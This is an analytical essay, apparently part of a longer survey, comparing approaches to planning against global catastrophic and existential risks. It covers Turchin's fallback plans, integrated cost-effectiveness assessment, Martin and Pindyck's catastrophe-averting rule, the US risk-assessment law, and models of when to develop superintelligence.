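His definition of success also suits Plan A much better than the other plans. People who survive a catastrophe in a submarine haven't prevented it, and records on the Moon would matter only after humans had gone extinct.

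The guesses don't help a planner decide which version of Plan A to pursue either, because Turchin's separate estimates for international control, decentralised monitoring and benevolent AI were 10% each. He would still prefer to begin by making people more aware of global risks, in the hope of getting international cooperation alongside decentralised monitoring. A democratic "super-UN" with a mandate to fight global problems might follow, and later it would use a limited AI, unable to improve itself, to watch for threats. This comes closer to a step-by-step plan than anything on the map, because each stage could make the next one easier, but Turchin offers no calculation showing that it beats the alternatives.

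Someone could also rely on a single plan, like people who expect a safe superintelligence to deal with all the other risks. Turchin prefers a combination, ideally of plans that reinforce one another. In 2018 he knew of only one comprehensive plan, which he attributed to Elon Musk. It combined safe AI and brain implants, solar energy and electric cars, and a colony of a million people on Mars as a backup, with the projects sharing money and technology. Turchin doubted that this was the best combination and thought the colony would be expensive and fragile.

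### Fallbacks and the six requirements

Turchin wants people to prepare Plans A to D at the same time but use them one at a time, so that Plan B is ready if Plan A fails. Preparing a backup in advance makes sense for refuges, because a crew that waits until a pandemic has begun to stock one with seeds may already be infected. It is less clearly right for climate change, where Turchin worries that work on the backup would discourage people from cutting emissions.

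The versions of Plan A are compatible only in their early stages. Researchers can study AI safety while diplomats negotiate a stronger United Nations, but eventually somebody has to control the worldwide system, and a super-UN, a superintelligence and a single powerful country can't all do so. Turchin regards the question of who takes control as itself a major global risk, because rivals could start a world war over it. He has no simple answer and hopes that peaceful integration will prevail. The map therefore leaves open what may be its most important decision, and doesn't specify when it would have to be made.

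Of the requirements, the map comes closest to meeting full scope. Turchin deliberately concentrates on general measures, because no one can be sure that a list of specific risks is complete, and a refuge might help against a danger nobody has thought of. But general measures don't work equally well against every risk. By his account, international control is best suited to weapons and asteroids, and a benevolent superintelligence to preventing dangerous AI. When a reader asked him to connect the risks to the measures, he replied that this would take another map. His subject is also human extinction, which is narrower than existential risk.

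Indestructibility is a defined end state, but Turchin expects to reach it through global surveillance. A planner would therefore have to add some protection against permanent totalitarianism before adopting indestructibility as a goal.

Very few of the subgoals have a test for completion. The Mars colony has a target of a million self-sufficient people, but entries such as "funding" and "education" don't specify how much would be enough. The map also names no person or organization responsible for any step. Turchin justifies only part of the order. He gives good reasons for putting research before preparation and cheap measures before expensive ones, but when a reader asked why some boxes in Plan A had no lines between them, he explained that they were themes, not consecutive steps.

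Turchin takes the possibility of failure more seriously than most planners do, and his series of fallback plans is the best feature of his map. But he doesn't explain how to tell when to switch from one plan to the next. He wants people to move to Plan B as soon as Plan A appears to be failing, but failure could look very different for a treaty, a surveillance network and a superintelligence. With a superintelligence, there might be no time to switch.

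Turchin acknowledges most of these problems. At the end of the 2018 paper, he also admits that the world has no agreed picture of the risks and no prevention plan that the international community accepts. Researchers have plenty of ideas but don't know which are best, and there is no agent to act on humanity's behalf.

Turchin still thinks a plan is worth having because it helps people orient themselves among the possibilities. This is a reasonable defence of the map as a catalogue, since a navy or a charity could find a neglected project on it without accepting the rest. It is a weaker reason for governments to follow one row to the end, because they could easily choose a version of Plan A that increased the danger. Some plans are worse than having no plan, and Turchin himself lists several bad ones.

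## Integrated assessments: choosing actions without ordering them

Turchin listed what a planner would need to know to compare plans, but he didn't do the calculation. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), the think tank whose paper the forum contributor found, wanted to do it for every risk at once. Seth Baum and Anthony Barrett, who founded GCRI in 2011, set out the method in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk* (2018). By "integrated assessment" they mean a single study that puts all the risks, and the actions against them, on a common scale.

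### Four questions and a formula

The method begins with four questions: what are the risks, how big are they, what actions can reduce them, and by how much? Baum and Barrett insist on the last two because spending money on a large risk isn't necessarily worthwhile. The available actions might barely affect it or cost too much for what they achieve.

To compare actions, they use a measure of cost-effectiveness that they adapted from Barrett's earlier work:

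cost-effectiveness = (P₀ − Pₐ) × X / C

P₀ is the probability of a global catastrophe if nobody takes the action, Pₐ is the probability if somebody does, C is the cost of the action, and X is the severity of the catastrophe. For example, an action that costs $2 billion and lowers the probability from 10% to 9.5% reduces it by a quarter of a percentage point per billion dollars, which is then multiplied by X.

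Baum and Barrett give X the same value for every catastrophe, so it doesn't affect the ranking and a planner can leave it out. This is convenient because published estimates of the value of preventing a global catastrophe range from $10 billion to infinity, according to *Value of GCR Information* (Barrett 2017).

The disadvantage is that a pandemic killing a tenth of humanity counts the same as extinction. Baum and Barrett acknowledge this, though they think people often exaggerate the gap between extinction and smaller catastrophes. In their view, Parfit's comparison of the two nuclear wars assumes that the surviving 1% would soon rebuild. If the survivors never did, the loss could be comparable to extinction. Someone planning against existential risk could count only the catastrophes from which humanity would not recover, but would then have to estimate the chance of recovery. Baum and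 Barrett consider the aftermath of catastrophes the largest area of uncertainty in the field.

### Filling the knapsack

Choosing actions on a limited budget is what mathematicians call a knapsack problem, like choosing the most valuable set of items that will fit in a bag. The most valuable single item may be the wrong choice if it leaves no room for two others that are worth more together.

Suppose a planner has a budget of 10. Action A costs 6 and cuts the probability of catastrophe by 3 percentage points. B costs 5 and cuts it by 2.4 points, and C costs 5 and cuts it by 2.3. A has the largest effect and is also the most cost-effective, at 0.5 points per unit of money, compared with 0.48 for B and 0.46 for C. But buying A leaves only 4, which isn't enough for B or C. B and C together use the whole budget and cut the probability by 4.7 points.

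That total assumes the effects of B and C add up. They might overlap, for instance if B and C were both ways of detecting the same new disease early. Or C might depend on A, as an inspection scheme would depend on a project to develop its detectors. The table shows the cut in risk, in percentage points, for every set the planner can afford.

| Actions | Cost | Effects add up | B and C overlap | C works only after A |
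|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| C | 5 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0 |
| B and C | 10 | **4.7** | 2.8 | 2.4 |

If B and C overlap so much that together they cut only 2.8 points, A becomes the best choice, though nothing about A has changed. A is also the best choice if C has no effect without A, since B and C together then cut only B's 2.4 points.

Baum and Barrett recognise that some actions lower several risks and others lower one risk while raising another, so they rephrase their questions to be about "systems of risk" and "suites of actions". This helps a planner choose the right set of actions but not put them in order, because the total for B and C is 4.7 points whichever comes first.

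To order the actions, the planner has to add information that the four questions don't cover. If the budget rose to 16, the planner could afford all three actions. The dependence of C on A would then become a rule about timing, requiring A before C but allowing B at any point.

Money that arrives in instalments has a similar effect. Suppose the planner receives 5 this year and 5 next year, and that B and C lower the risk every year once they are in place. Starting with B is slightly better, because it gives 0.1 points more protection in the first year. But if C is a treaty that countries will sign only this year, the planner should start with C.

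The difficulty is in finding out which actions depend on others, how long each takes and when an opportunity will disappear, not in the mathematics. Barrett says his framework doesn't explicitly account for budgets or the sequence of decisions. He suggests that decision-makers could start with the most cost-effective action, then take the next most cost-effective, and continue until they run out of money or reach a target level of risk.

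That procedure produces a sequence, and it is probably the most practical option when nobody can examine every combination. But in the example above it would select A and then stop, for a cut of 3 points instead of 4.7. The loss is usually smaller when each action uses only a little of the budget, because less money is left over at the end. It could be serious for a plan built around a few very large projects.

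### When the actions are large enough to change the economy

In *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck found a further reason not to judge actions one at a time, which applies even if the actions are unrelated. They consider projects to prevent disasters, where the cost of the projects and the damage from the disasters are large enough to change how rich society is as a whole.

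In their simplest example, two disasters are certain to happen unless averted, and each will halve people's future consumption. If people faced only one, they would be willing to give up 33% of their consumption, now and in the future, to avert it. When they face both, they expect to be much poorer, so what they have left matters more to them, and they would give up 40% to avert one. They would give up 60% to avert both, rather than 80%, because giving up a second 40% hurts more than giving up the first.

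Suppose averting each disaster costs 35%. Both projects pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, since each has a benefit of 40%. But people should avert only one, because averting the other would then be worth only 33% of what they have left, less than the 35% it costs.

Martin and Pindyck's general rule uses two numbers for each catastrophe. One is w, the largest share of consumption that people would give up for ever to avert that catastrophe alone. The other is τ, the share they would actually have to pay. The rule also depends on risk aversion, η, which measures how much more a given loss hurts people who are already poor. When η is greater than 1, the benefit and cost of averting a catastrophe are

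B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1.

The best set of projects is the one with the highest value of

(1 + the sum of the Bs) / (the product of all the (1 + K)s).

Benefits add up, while costs multiply, so each extra project makes the next one harder to justify.

The rule gives odd results. Another of their examples, with η = 2, has one large catastrophe and two smaller ones. Averting the large one is worth 50% of consumption and costs 33%. Averting either of the smaller ones is worth 37.5% and costs 20%. The table gives the score for each combination, where doing nothing scores 1.

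| Catastrophes averted | Worth, as a share of consumption | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small | 37.5% | 20% | 1.28 |
| The large one | 50% | 33% | 1.33 |
| The large one and one small | 62% | 47% | 1.39 |
| All three | 69% | 57% | 1.37 |
| Both small | 55% | 36% | **1.41** |

Someone who could avert only one catastrophe should choose the large one, but the best set of catastrophes to avert does not include it. Martin and Pindyck conclude that dealing with the most serious catastrophe first and then deciding about the rest is a plausible approach, but the wrong one.

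This complicates a step-by-step plan, because the best first step depends on how many steps will follow. If funding might run out after one project, it makes sense to start with the large catastrophe and accept a slightly lower score if funding continues. If funding for two projects is secure, both should address the small catastrophes.

Martin and Pindyck also apply the rule to seven real catastrophes. In the table, "avert" marks the catastrophes in the best set at each level of risk aversion. The percentages are shares of consumption.

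| Catastrophe | Events per year | Average loss | Cost of averting | Worth if η = 2 | Worth if η = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very severe virus | 0.02 | 17% | 2% | 15.9%, avert | 30.9%, avert |
| Climate catastrophe | 0.004 | 20% | 4% | 4.8% | 18.0%, avert |
| Nuclear terrorism | 0.04 | 5.5% | 3% | 8.6%, avert | 14.1%, avert |
| Bioterrorism | 0.04 | 3% | 3% | 4.7%, avert | 7.9% |
| Floods | 0.17 | 1% | 2% | 6.1%, avert | 9.6%, avert |
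| Storms | 0.14 | 1% | 2% | 5.1%, avert | 8.2% |
| Earthquakes | 0.03 | 1% | 1% | 1.1% | 2.0% |

Each of the seven catastrophes passes an ordinary cost-benefit test at both levels of risk aversion, but averting all seven isn't best at either level. It would be best only if people had low risk aversion and gave the future nearly as much weight as the present. Raising risk aversion (η) from 2 to 4 adds the climate catastrophe, which is rare but severe, to the best set to avert and removes bioterrorism and storms. Martin and Pindyck regard η as a choice for policymakers, so people could agree on all the facts about these catastrophes and still choose different sets.

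Martin and Pindyck stress that their numbers are very rough. For nuclear terrorism, they averaged a high estimate of about 7% a year with a low one of 0.5%. For a severe virus, they found no estimate of the cost of prevention and used a best guess. To count deaths, they treated the loss of a given share of the population as equivalent to a fall in consumption five times as large.

The list also fits existential risk badly. It includes floods and earthquakes but not AI, and Martin and Pindyck deliberately ignore nuclear war and asteroids. Their catastrophes can recur and each takes away part of consumption, whereas human extinction would happen once and take away all of it, which would be infinitely bad under their formula. A planner would have to change the model before using it for existential risks.

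The general point still holds for large projects. The ordinary test works well enough for a charity with a few million dollars, because nothing it buys will change the size of the economy. A government or group of governments carrying out a unified plan could easily reach the scale at which the test fails. To find the right answer, the planner then has to check every combination of projects. Seven projects have 128 combinations, and thirty have more than a billion.

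Like the knapsack method, the rule selects a set. The chosen projects all start at once, and people pay for them for ever.

### How much depends on the probability of nuclear war

Both methods need probabilities, and an example in Barrett's paper shows how sensitive the results can be. He compares tracking and deflecting asteroids, which would cost $7.5 billion over 30 years, with storing a year's food for all of humanity, then seven billion people, which would cost $1.8 trillion. He assumes that each measure would prevent between 10% and 90% of the catastrophes it works against.

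Tracking works only against asteroids that astronomers can see well in advance. Stored food could also help people survive a dark comet impact or a nuclear war. Barrett's results, converted to the reduction in the yearly probability of catastrophe per billion dollars, are approximately as follows.

| | Tracking asteroids | Storing food |
|---|---|---|
| Counting only asteroids and comets | 40 in a billion | 2 in a billion |
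| Counting nuclear war as well | 40 in a billion | 100 in a billion |

An analyst who studied only objects from space would choose tracking, but one who also considered nuclear war would choose food. This is the best argument for integrated assessment, because separate studies of each risk would have missed much of the value of the food.

However, the result depends heavily on the probability of nuclear war. Barrett assumes a yearly chance between zero and 0.1%, with 0.01% as the most likely value. The average of his distribution is higher, about 0.037%, and using that average puts food ahead. If the chance were 0.01% and everything else stayed at its average, tracking would be the better choice. Food becomes the better choice at about 0.013%.

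Nobody can estimate the risk of nuclear war that precisely. *A Conversation with Seth Baum on October 2, 2013* (2013), notes from a meeting with the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes a detailed study by Baum, Barrett and a colleague of war between the United States and Russia. Their estimates for a given year ranged over several orders of magnitude, partly because they didn't know how people would respond to a false alarm.

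The highest estimates that Willis and colleagues report, above 80% for this century, imply a yearly chance of nuclear war of at least 1.6%, which is sixteen times the top of Barrett's range. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since some nuclear wars would be too small to cause a global catastrophe. But if every nuclear war caused one, stored food would be more than a hundred times as cost-effective as tracking asteroids. If the chance of nuclear war were negligible, tracking would be nearly twenty times as cost-effective as food.

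Nobody knows what a 200-megaton asteroid impact would do to civilisation in the long run, even though asteroids are the best understood of the risks. Baum and Barrett discuss a study that combined the size, speed, angle and density of possible asteroids to find the probability of an impact at least that large. It found that most of the danger comes from objects between 300 metres and one kilometre across, smaller than earlier studies had suggested, but it measured only the energy of impacts and not their effects on civilisation.

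There are no past events to count for superintelligence, so Barrett and Baum built a fault tree, a diagram of the conditions that would all have to hold for a catastrophe to happen. People would have to be capable of building a superintelligence, start an AI improving itself, fail to contain it, and fail to give it safe goals. The AI would also have to fail to adopt safe goals by itself and be impossible to deter. If each of these six conditions had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance of catastrophe would be 26%. At 50% each, it would be below 2%.

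A fault tree still helps find places to intervene, because preventing any one of the conditions would be enough. But Baum and Barrett accept that this kind of uncertainty makes it hard to calculate the best set of actions.

Barrett deals with uncertainty by calculating how much research is worth. Suppose the best action on current knowledge costs 5 and cuts the probability by 2 points, and research then reveals an action that cuts it by 3 points for the same cost. The research was worth up to 2.5, because spending 7.5 in total to cut 3 points is as cost-effective as spending 5 to cut 2. In the example of asteroids and food, removing all the uncertainty would be worth about $2 billion if the analysis included nuclear war, and $400 million if it didn't.

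This gives the method one ordered step, which is to do research before a large purchase if the research could change the choice and costs less than it is worth. Turchin also puts research first, but Barrett's calculation can show when to stop studying and start acting. The calculation's main weakness is that it assumes research removes all the uncertainty, which real research never does, so its figures are upper limits. Baum mentioned to GiveWell another problem with research on nuclear war, which is that publishing an estimate may lead people to change their behaviour and so make the estimate out of date.

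### The American assessment

The nearest official equivalent is the assessment Congress ordered in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. The law requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate it with officials from across the government, including the national security adviser, NASA and the Geological Survey. Besides the list of threats and the 30-year estimates, the report to Congress must include a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall significantly in the next ten years, and why.

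These requirements correspond to Baum and Barrett's questions about what the risks are and how big they are. The Act does not require the report to cover which actions would reduce the risks, or by how much. It does require recommendations for new laws, but these are about improving the assessment itself.

Congress set a deadline of 23 December 2023 for the first report and required another every ten years. RAND's study for the department came out after that deadline, and RAND announced it in *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* on 31 October 2024. A ten-year interval makes sense for supervolcanoes but is far too long for AI, where forecasters have had to revise their views within three months.

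Willis and colleagues concluded that overall global catastrophic risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade. The table summarises their findings for each hazard, apart from the likelihoods given earlier.

| Hazard | Most serious consequences | Next ten years | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Makes other catastrophes worse, destabilises society, may leave humans without power | Appears to be rising, by an unknown amount | Little data and little rigorous modelling |
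| Asteroids and comets | Worldwide destruction, possible extinction | Steady or falling | Geological record and observations of the sky |
| Nuclear war | Hundreds of millions of direct deaths, billions of indirect ones, possible extinction | Rising | Good for direct effects, weaker for indirect ones |
| Climate change | Death, disruption and damage to ecosystems | Rising | Good for temperatures in the near term, weaker for later decades and tipping points |
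| Pandemics | Widespread illness and death, severe economic disruption | Rising | Good for natural outbreaks, poor for accidents and attacks |
| Supervolcanoes | Damage to the environment and ecosystems, then social instability | Steady or falling | Good for regional effects, limited for timing and global effects |

The study also shows that larger asteroids arrive much less often. An object about 30 metres across, which could devastate a city, arrives roughly every 100 years, while one of about 300 metres, which could devastate a country, arrives every 100,000 years. A planner could use these figures directly in Baum and Barrett's formula as the probability before anyone acts.

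Most of the other figures needed for the formula are missing. The summary gives no combined probability for the six hazards, and a section of the full report is titled "Why We Do Not Focus on Probabilities". The grid of possible measures doesn't show their costs or how much each would lower the risk. Willis and colleagues also name interactions among the hazards as one of four factors driving the overall risk, along with technological change, the state of global governance and failures of human development. A list with a separate entry for each hazard can't capture those interactions.

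The department received a good description of the risks and a list of possible measures, but not the comparison between measures that an integrated assessment is supposed to provide. Leaving out the comparison is easy to defend, because a precise ranking based on guesses about AI and engineered pandemics could do more harm than a table with acknowledged gaps.

The same Act requires a strategy for keeping civilians alive after a catastrophe, and this has a more definite sequence. The Secretary adds the strategy to the government's existing emergency plans as an annex. According to the U.S. Code, an exercise to test it must follow within a year of that, and the Secretary must report to Congress within a year of the exercise. But the Act sets no deadline for the annex, so the later deadlines don't begin until somebody writes it. It is unclear whether the strategy had appeared by late 2026.

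The Act also gives the Secretary no new authority, except to coordinate and facilitate the required assessments and reports. If the assessment had shown that a nuclear weapons treaty or a limit on AI development was the best action, the Secretary would have had no new power to bring it about.

### What became of the full assessment

GCRI announced its own assessment in 2015. Baum (2015), in *What Are the Best Ways to Prevent Global Catastrophe?*, called it the institute's new "flagship" project and described three stages. The researchers would first analyse the risks and how they interact, then evaluate actions to reduce them, including their costs and any moral or legal problems. Finally, they would compare those actions with what people were already doing, to find where extra support would help most. They planned to move back and forth between the stages to fill in gaps.

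Baum warned that a small group would not finish the project quickly. His best example of progress was work on nuclear war, where the institute had estimated the probability of one type of war and developed ideas for surviving the nuclear winter that might follow. He also noted that the best action varies by person, so the project might never have produced a single ranking for everyone.

The institute intended to involve the people who would have to act, which would have made the results more realistic. Baum and Barrett explain that if a government cannot take an action, the researchers should drop it from the knapsack. If the government could take it but doesn't want to, the effort of persuading it should count toward the resources the action requires. An arms treaty that seems to require few resources might then be one of the most demanding items on the list.

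By 2018 the institute had a concept and some initial work, but it seems never to have published a complete assessment. In mid-2025, GCRI's web page *Cross-Risk Evaluation & Prioritization* still described integrated assessment as the overarching framework for its work. The page lists the 2018 paper and several studies of narrower decisions, such as whether to use nuclear explosives to deflect asteroids, but no finished assessment of all the risks.

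The narrower studies may have been a better use of a small team's time. To advise on asteroid deflection, researchers have to compare the danger from asteroids with the danger from keeping explosives to deflect them. They don't need to estimate the probability of superintelligence or a supereruption, and a space agency could use their answer without waiting for research on the other risks.

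## Which risk to deal with first

Work on asteroids can go ahead separately from work on most other risks. But order matters when work on one risk affects another, or when one risk shrinks with time while another accumulates.

### State risks and transition risks

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* separates risks by how they depend on time. State risks accumulate for as long as a condition lasts. While countries keep nuclear arsenals, for example, the chance of nuclear war is nearly twice as high over twenty years as over ten. A transition risk comes from moving from one condition to another, such as by building the first superintelligence, and people face it only once. The term is Ord's, according to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Bostrom calls it a step risk.

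If there were only state risks, hurrying would always help, since every year without a remedy adds to the total risk. If there were only transition risks of a fixed size, the order would make no difference. Facing a 10% risk and a 20% risk leaves a 72% chance of survival in either order.

Choosing which risk to deal with first is difficult when we face both kinds, because some dangerous transitions would end a state risk. One example from the forum essay is biological research that might make pandemics permanently less likely but raise the danger for a short time. Waiting gives people time to make such a transition safer, but the state risk continues in the meantime.

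The risk added by waiting varies enormously. A 50-year delay adds only about a five-in-a-million chance that a three-kilometre asteroid will strike, so asteroids are not a reason to rush a dangerous technology. With a state risk of 1% a year, the same delay would add an almost 40% chance of catastrophe.

### Superintelligence before other dangerous technologies

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that superintelligence should arrive before some other dangerous technologies, such as advanced nanotechnology, which could build things atom by atom. A safe superintelligence would virtually eliminate natural risks and could protect people from many human-made ones. But getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer, as Bostrom wrote in a 2002 paper quoted in the forum's entry on *Differential technological development*.

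Suppose nanotechnology carries a 10% risk of extinction and superintelligence 20%. If nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive both, and their chance of survival is 72%. If superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, their chance is 80%. The advantage disappears if building superintelligence first means less preparation, which raises its risk to 28%.

The argument assumes that somebody will develop the other technologies sooner or later. Bostrom calls this the technology completion conjecture: unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that is possible. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, tests the conjecture against the history of bans. Countries agreed to ban blinding laser weapons in 1995, before anyone had used them in battle, and interest in them seems to have stayed low. Bans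 tend to work when a technology needs large and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single body decides. But Sandberg found no ban that was completely effective, and expects bans to fail against deadly technologies that people can develop cheaply in small laboratories. If a ban on nanotechnology could hold for a century, there would be much less reason to put superintelligence ahead of it.

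It is also uncertain how much danger a superintelligence would remove. Sandberg points out that humans are superintelligent compared with most animals, yet our own inventions often surprise us. A superintelligence might be unable to handle some risks, and its existence might create new ones. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers what would happen if AI compressed a century of progress into a decade. The last century's inventions included penicillin, but also biological weapons and the atomic bomb. In the example above, if superintelligence only halved the risk from nanotechnology, the chance of survival would be 76%, and the risk from superintelligence itself would have to rise to just 24% or so to cancel the advantage of developing it first.

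The claim that other technologies would do little to make superintelligence safer is more convincing for nanotechnology than for some alternatives. Bostrom himself wanted people to pursue intelligence augmentation vigorously, because it could help with many risks. The effect of brain emulation, running a copy of a human brain on a computer, is less clear. *Superintelligence 27*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, reports his view that emulation would probably make the first transition safer. But people might then face a second transition, from emulations to AI, so the total risk could be higher or lower.

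Bostrom's preferred order doesn't require superintelligence to come soon, only before the other technologies. He thought the state risks of a world without superintelligence were low compared with the risk of building it, and that faster progress in computer hardware was probably bad.

Kenzi Amodei, whose objections appear in the same post, questioned whether the state risks are low. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but no sign of any civilisation that has spread through space, so at least one step between a lifeless planet and such a civilisation must be very hard. If that step is still ahead of us, something probably destroys civilisations at about our stage. The cause is unlikely to be a superintelligence that takes over and colonises space, since we would be able to see that. Other dangers, including unknown ones, would then deserve more weight. A commenter replied that the known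 risks don't look nearly deadly enough to stop almost every civilisation, which suggests the hard step is behind us. Another pointed out that an AI could destroy its makers without leaving their planet. Amodei's argument is a reason to be less sure that waiting is safe, but it is too speculative for a planner to estimate the yearly risk from it.

### Speeding up protection

A planner can try to influence the order in which technologies are invented. Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to slow down the development of dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speed up the development of those that reduce it.

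The order in which technologies are invented can be a historical accident with large consequences. Sandberg sees no strong reason why people had to invent vaccines after they began long sea voyages. If vaccines had come first, they could have prevented the massive pandemics that followed in the Americas. If space rockets had come before nuclear weapons, people might have settled away from Earth by the time nuclear war was possible.

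Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the principle into something that a research funder could use. Instead of trying to classify whole technologies as good or bad, they start with a specific risk and look for ways that one technology in a portfolio could reduce the danger from another. Sandberg, one of the co-authors, describes three ways this can happen:

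- Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself, as when engineers fitted nuclear weapons with locks against unauthorised use.
- Defensive technologies leave it alone but reduce the harm, as a vaccine does with an engineered virus.
- Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does for fossil fuels.

When Sandbrink and colleagues announced the paper, they said they had considered calling the idea "responsible innovation sequencing". The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), uses yet another name but keeps the main argument. The approach works only if people can anticipate what a technology will do and influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues think both are sometimes possible. They present the approach as one way to generate options, which still need a broader assessment.

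Influencing the timing may be the easier part. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% for every doubling of the total number shipped, so ten doublings cut the price by almost 90%. People who buy panels early therefore make them affordable for everyone else sooner.

Predicting the effects is harder. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar because they saw no military value in it, and American engineers used it to build a stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks prediction is more reliable when the danger comes from a technology's defining feature, as with making a virus more transmissible.

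Speeding up protection is usually easier than delaying a danger, because a plan that relies on delay needs much more coordination. Suppose 20 laboratories could each release a dangerous technology, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. If they decide independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one will release it. To develop a protective technology, only one of the 20 has to decide correctly.

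### How long to wait

If people can make a transition safer by waiting, a simple calculation shows how long they should wait. Suppose the state risk is 0.2% a year until the transition, and a successful transition ends it. The transition risk starts at 20% and halves every ten years as people learn more. With a state risk of s a year, the chance of surviving both the delay and a transition after T years is

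(1 − s)^T × (1 − 0.2 × 0.5^(T/10)).

These numbers are only illustrative. The table shows the results for two levels of state risk.

| Delay in years | Transition risk by then | Survival, state risk 0.2% a year | Survival, state risk 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 7 | 12.3% | 86.5% | **81.7%** |
| 10 | 10% | 88.2% | 81.4% |
| 20 | 5% | 91.3% | 77.7% |
| 30 | 2.5% | **91.8%** | 72.1% |
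| 40 | 1.25% | 91.2% | 66.1% |

At first, waiting another year lowers the transition risk by about 1.3 percentage points and adds only about 0.2 points of state risk. After 30 years, another year lowers the transition risk by less than 0.2 points, so waiting is no longer worth it. The best delay is about 28 years. If the state risk is 1% a year, the best delay falls to about seven years, and waiting for 30 would be considerably worse than not waiting. If the state risk is above about 1.7% a year, it is best to go ahead immediately.

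*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* derives the general rule. People should go ahead when waiting another year would raise the chance of a successful transition by the same proportion as that year's state risk would lower it. If the transition risk falls by 10% of its value each year and the state risk is 0.1% a year, people should go ahead when the transition risk is about 1%.

Nobody knows the state risk well enough to use this rule with confidence. Ord estimates the total existential risk this century at one in six and the risk from AI at one in ten, which leaves roughly 7% for everything else. Spread evenly over the century, that is a little under 0.1% a year, and the best delay in the model would be about 40 years. But the estimates of nuclear war discussed earlier differ by a factor of more than forty, and it is unclear how likely a nuclear war would be to cause an existential catastrophe.

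The transition risk is almost as uncertain. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) cites one survey in which the median expert gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome from human-level AI, and another in which the average estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe was 18%. With a state risk of 0.2% a year, the best delay is about eight years if the transition risk starts at 5%, and about 27 years if it starts at 18%.

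A planner who expects safety research to be slow could favour either a longer delay or none. If the 20% risk halves every two years, people need to wait only about ten years. If it halves every 30 years, they should wait about 40. But if it halves only once a century, waiting reduces the risk so slowly that they should go ahead at once.

The model also assumes that one decision-maker acts for all of humanity and can enforce a delay, which is the hard part of current proposals to delay superintelligence. A government that feared for its own survival might count its state risk as 1% a year when the risk to humanity was 0.2%. It would go ahead once the transition risk had fallen to about 13%, while humanity would do better to wait until it was below 3%. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* therefore warns that publishing a safety technique could backfire if it made the transition risk acceptable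 to such a government but not to humanity. In the model, the government launches earlier, which mostly wastes the technique's safety benefit. The earlier launch would increase the total risk if the lost years would have been enough to negotiate an agreement to wait.

The best delay also depends on whose lives count. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom considers only people who already exist, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting, because everyone alive today will die without some medical breakthrough. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best course is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

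That does not answer the question of how to minimise existential risk. Bostrom had planned to analyse that question too, but left it for future work, as he explains in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Someone who also counts future generations has much more to lose from a failed transition, and so has a stronger reason to wait.

### Launching or going without

In *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, Baum (2014) studied a starker version of the choice, in which people either use a dangerous technology or live without it. He compares it to playing Russian roulette for a million dollars. Most people would refuse, but a poor person with an illness that the money could cure might reasonably accept.

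People have already faced the dilemma at least once. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought this was extremely unlikely but ended their report by calling for further work, and the United States tested the bomb anyway.

Baum and Barrett point out that the decision to launch a superintelligence depends on the other risks as well as on the AI. If a safe superintelligence would end all the other risks, launching it is safer only when its own risk is lower than the total risk of going without it. For example, if going without it carries a 30% risk, launching is safer when the AI's risk is below 30%. Any risk that would remain after a successful launch lowers this threshold. With a 10% risk remaining, it falls to about 22%.

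Which risk to deal with first depends on how far ahead people look. If the existential risk without superintelligence is 0.2% a year, it adds up to 18% over one century and 33% over two. Launching superintelligence at a 20% risk is therefore slightly worse than going one century without it, but much better than going two. If the state risk never falls, humanity will eventually go extinct, so any chance of a successful launch is better than none.

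That conclusion depends on there being no other way to reduce the state risk. Suppose treaties, better medicine and other measures halved it every 50 years. Starting from 0.2% a year, the risk over all future time would then be less than 14%, and launching superintelligence at a 20% risk would never be the safer choice. A planner who thinks humanity can reach existential security without superintelligence should therefore demand a much safer system than one who doesn't.

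### When to do the work

Preparing for a risk often takes years, so the first risk people will face isn't necessarily the first they should work on. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) examines when an hour of work does the most good.

Work on a distant danger can easily go to waste. Someone might spend a decade making one type of AI safer, only to learn that another type was more dangerous, or that the industry would have solved the problem anyway. Ord calls this problem nearsightedness, and it is a reason to wait until the danger is closer.

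Other effects favour starting early. If a whole field is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it sooner helps more. Training and better organisation bring benefits for longer the sooner they begin, and recruiting people early can multiply the labour available later. Some research also has to happen in stages, each of which must be finished before the next can start.

Ord concludes that work should begin with general resources and strategy, leaving most work on specific risks until later but allowing enough time for research that has to proceed in stages. He thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, and that recruiting people or improving the field's direction was worth ten times as much. He made an exception for early research that would show whether a risk was real or attract other researchers.

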